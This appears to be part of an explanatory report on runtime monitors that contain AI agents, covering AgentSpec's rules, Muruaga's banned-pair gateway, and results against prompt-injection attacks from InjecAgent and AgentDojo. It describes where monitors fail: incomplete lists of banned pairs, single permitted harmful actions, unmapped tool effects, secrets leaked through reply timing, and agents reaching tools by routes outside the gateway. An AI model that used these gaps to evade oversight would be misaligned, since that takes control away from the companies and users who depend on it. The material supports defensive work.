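Wang and colleagues built AgentSpec into LangChain, a widely used framework for agents. AgentSpec checks the rules before each action, after each result and when the agent finishes. If no rule matches, the action goes ahead, so a forgotten rule lets through an action it should have stopped. AgentCore instead blocks an action if its permit rule is forgotten.

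They first tested it on an agent that writes and runs Python programs, using 750 risky instructions in 25 categories. The agent tried to run a program in 422 cases. In two categories, the 58 programs did not contain the intended flaw. In the other categories, the rules flagged 333 of 364 programs, or 91 per cent. The rules did worst on side-channel vulnerabilities, flagging only 3 of 25 programs.

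Flagging a program only paused it for review. The researchers examined each one themselves and let 58 of the 333 run because they judged them harmless. A busy employee might also approve dangerous programs, and AWS warns that relying on people as the main control can lead to approval fatigue.

The Python test also shows how hard coverage is. AgentSpec inspects a program's source code before the program runs, but doesn't check its individual actions after allowing it. One rule looks for web requests to addresses outside an approved list. Wang and colleagues note that tracking how data moves through the code would make detection more accurate. A program can build an address while it runs, so giving it network access only through a monitor is safer for containment.

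In a second test, an agent controlled a robotic arm and was told to do dangerous tasks such as pouring water on a laptop. Without AgentSpec, it carried out 0 to 79 per cent of these tasks, depending on the type of hazard. With AgentSpec, it carried out none of them, but its success rate on safe tasks fell from 58.6 to 54.3 per cent.

Wang and colleagues wrote these rules by hand from descriptions of the risks in the tests, so the results provide little evidence about hazards that nobody has anticipated. Rules that OpenAI's o1, a 2024 model, wrote from examples caught 87 per cent of the risky code in cases it hadn't seen. The reported delay is on the order of milliseconds.

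### Measured results for Bounded Agents

Muruaga's system puts a gateway outside the model and records the types of action taken in each session. A company lists pairs of types that must not occur together, such as reading confidential data and sending an external message. If one has already happened, the gateway refuses the other. The company can also list longer forbidden sequences, such as reading a document, writing a copy and sending the copy.

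The gateway prevents every prohibited outcome if each one requires both actions in at least one listed pair, the list doesn't change during the session, and the gateway admits actions one at a time. If the agent has taken one action in a listed pair, that action is already on record when the agent requests the other, so the gateway refuses the second.

A banned pair is stricter than the support agent's email rule because it applies in either order. The parent policy allows the agent to email a customer and then read a payment record, but the ban would block the read. The restricted policy still stays within its parent, but it blocks some legitimate work.

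The proof also depends on a complete list. Muruaga tested this with InjecAgent, a set of attacks on agents that use tools. None of its 544 data-theft attacks succeeded with the full list, but 39.9 per cent succeeded when he removed one pair from the list.

To measure protection without depending on whether a model would fall for an attack, he inserted the attacker's tool call after the agent's first legitimate one. On 609 combinations of tasks and attacks from AgentDojo, the results were:

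| Type of attack | Success without the gateway | Success with the gateway |
|---|---:|---:|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100% | 0% |
| Destroying data | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records or settings | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen of them used the same type of action as the user's task, so the gateway couldn't, for example, distinguish a malicious calendar entry from a requested one. The other four deleted files after reading them, a pair of actions that was missing from the list.

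The gateway disrupted legitimate work more than AgentSpec did. Across 949 combinations of tasks and attacks, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent, task success fell by 13.9 percentage points when the gateway refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated person approved those actions. On an otherwise idle laptop, the gateway made 99 per cent of its decisions within 0.24 milliseconds, excluding network time. For most agents, this is negligible compared with the model's response time.

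Muruaga works alone, designed some of the attacks himself, and used only artificial tests. No proof checker has verified his theorems. The zero in the first row is still credible because it follows from the ban itself and doesn't depend on the model resisting attacks.

Tripathi and colleagues report that their monitor intervened in 94.8 per cent of events that violated policy, while agents completed 86.9 per cent of their tasks. A monitor that enforced the whole policy and met all four conditions would have intervened every time. A company that wants to reduce risk may tolerate missing the other 5.2 per cent of violations, but it could not claim that the monitor contains the agent.

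### Harmful content and uncovered channels

A monitor can enforce every limit in the parent policy and still let through a harmful action that the policy permits. For example, if the child agent is allowed to email customer 123, the monitor can check the address, but the message might contain false information about a payment or another customer's details that somebody pasted into the ticket. In Muruaga's tests, 60.4 per cent of InjecAgent's 510 direct-harm attacks succeeded even with the full list of banned pairs, because each needed only one permitted action.

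Tighter rules on arguments can prevent some of this. AWS gives the example of an agent that looks up a customer, invents a different account number and transfers money to it. A temporal policy can require the account number to match the one the lookup returned. This works for values that can be copied exactly, such as account numbers and amounts, but the wording of an apology has no earlier value to match.

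A company can add a content filter for free text. AWS's *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore now supports Bedrock Guardrails in policy* (2026) announced checks on the inputs and outputs of gateway calls, which help detect hidden instructions and sensitive data. Such a filter can reduce leaks but can't prove that none will occur, because it depends on interpreting what a message means.

The monitor can't block effects it doesn't detect. It may allow a call to a reporting tool that sends email if the mapping from actions to effects omits the email, so the mapping has to be complete. An agent can also reveal a secret through the timing of permitted replies.

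The company can close the most direct channels by removing the agent's own passwords and blocking its network access except to the gateway. Each tool should also reject calls that don't come from the gateway, in case the agent finds another route. The company can test this by switching off the gateway and trying to reach every tool from the agent's machine. If a call succeeds, it went through a channel that the monitor doesn't cover.
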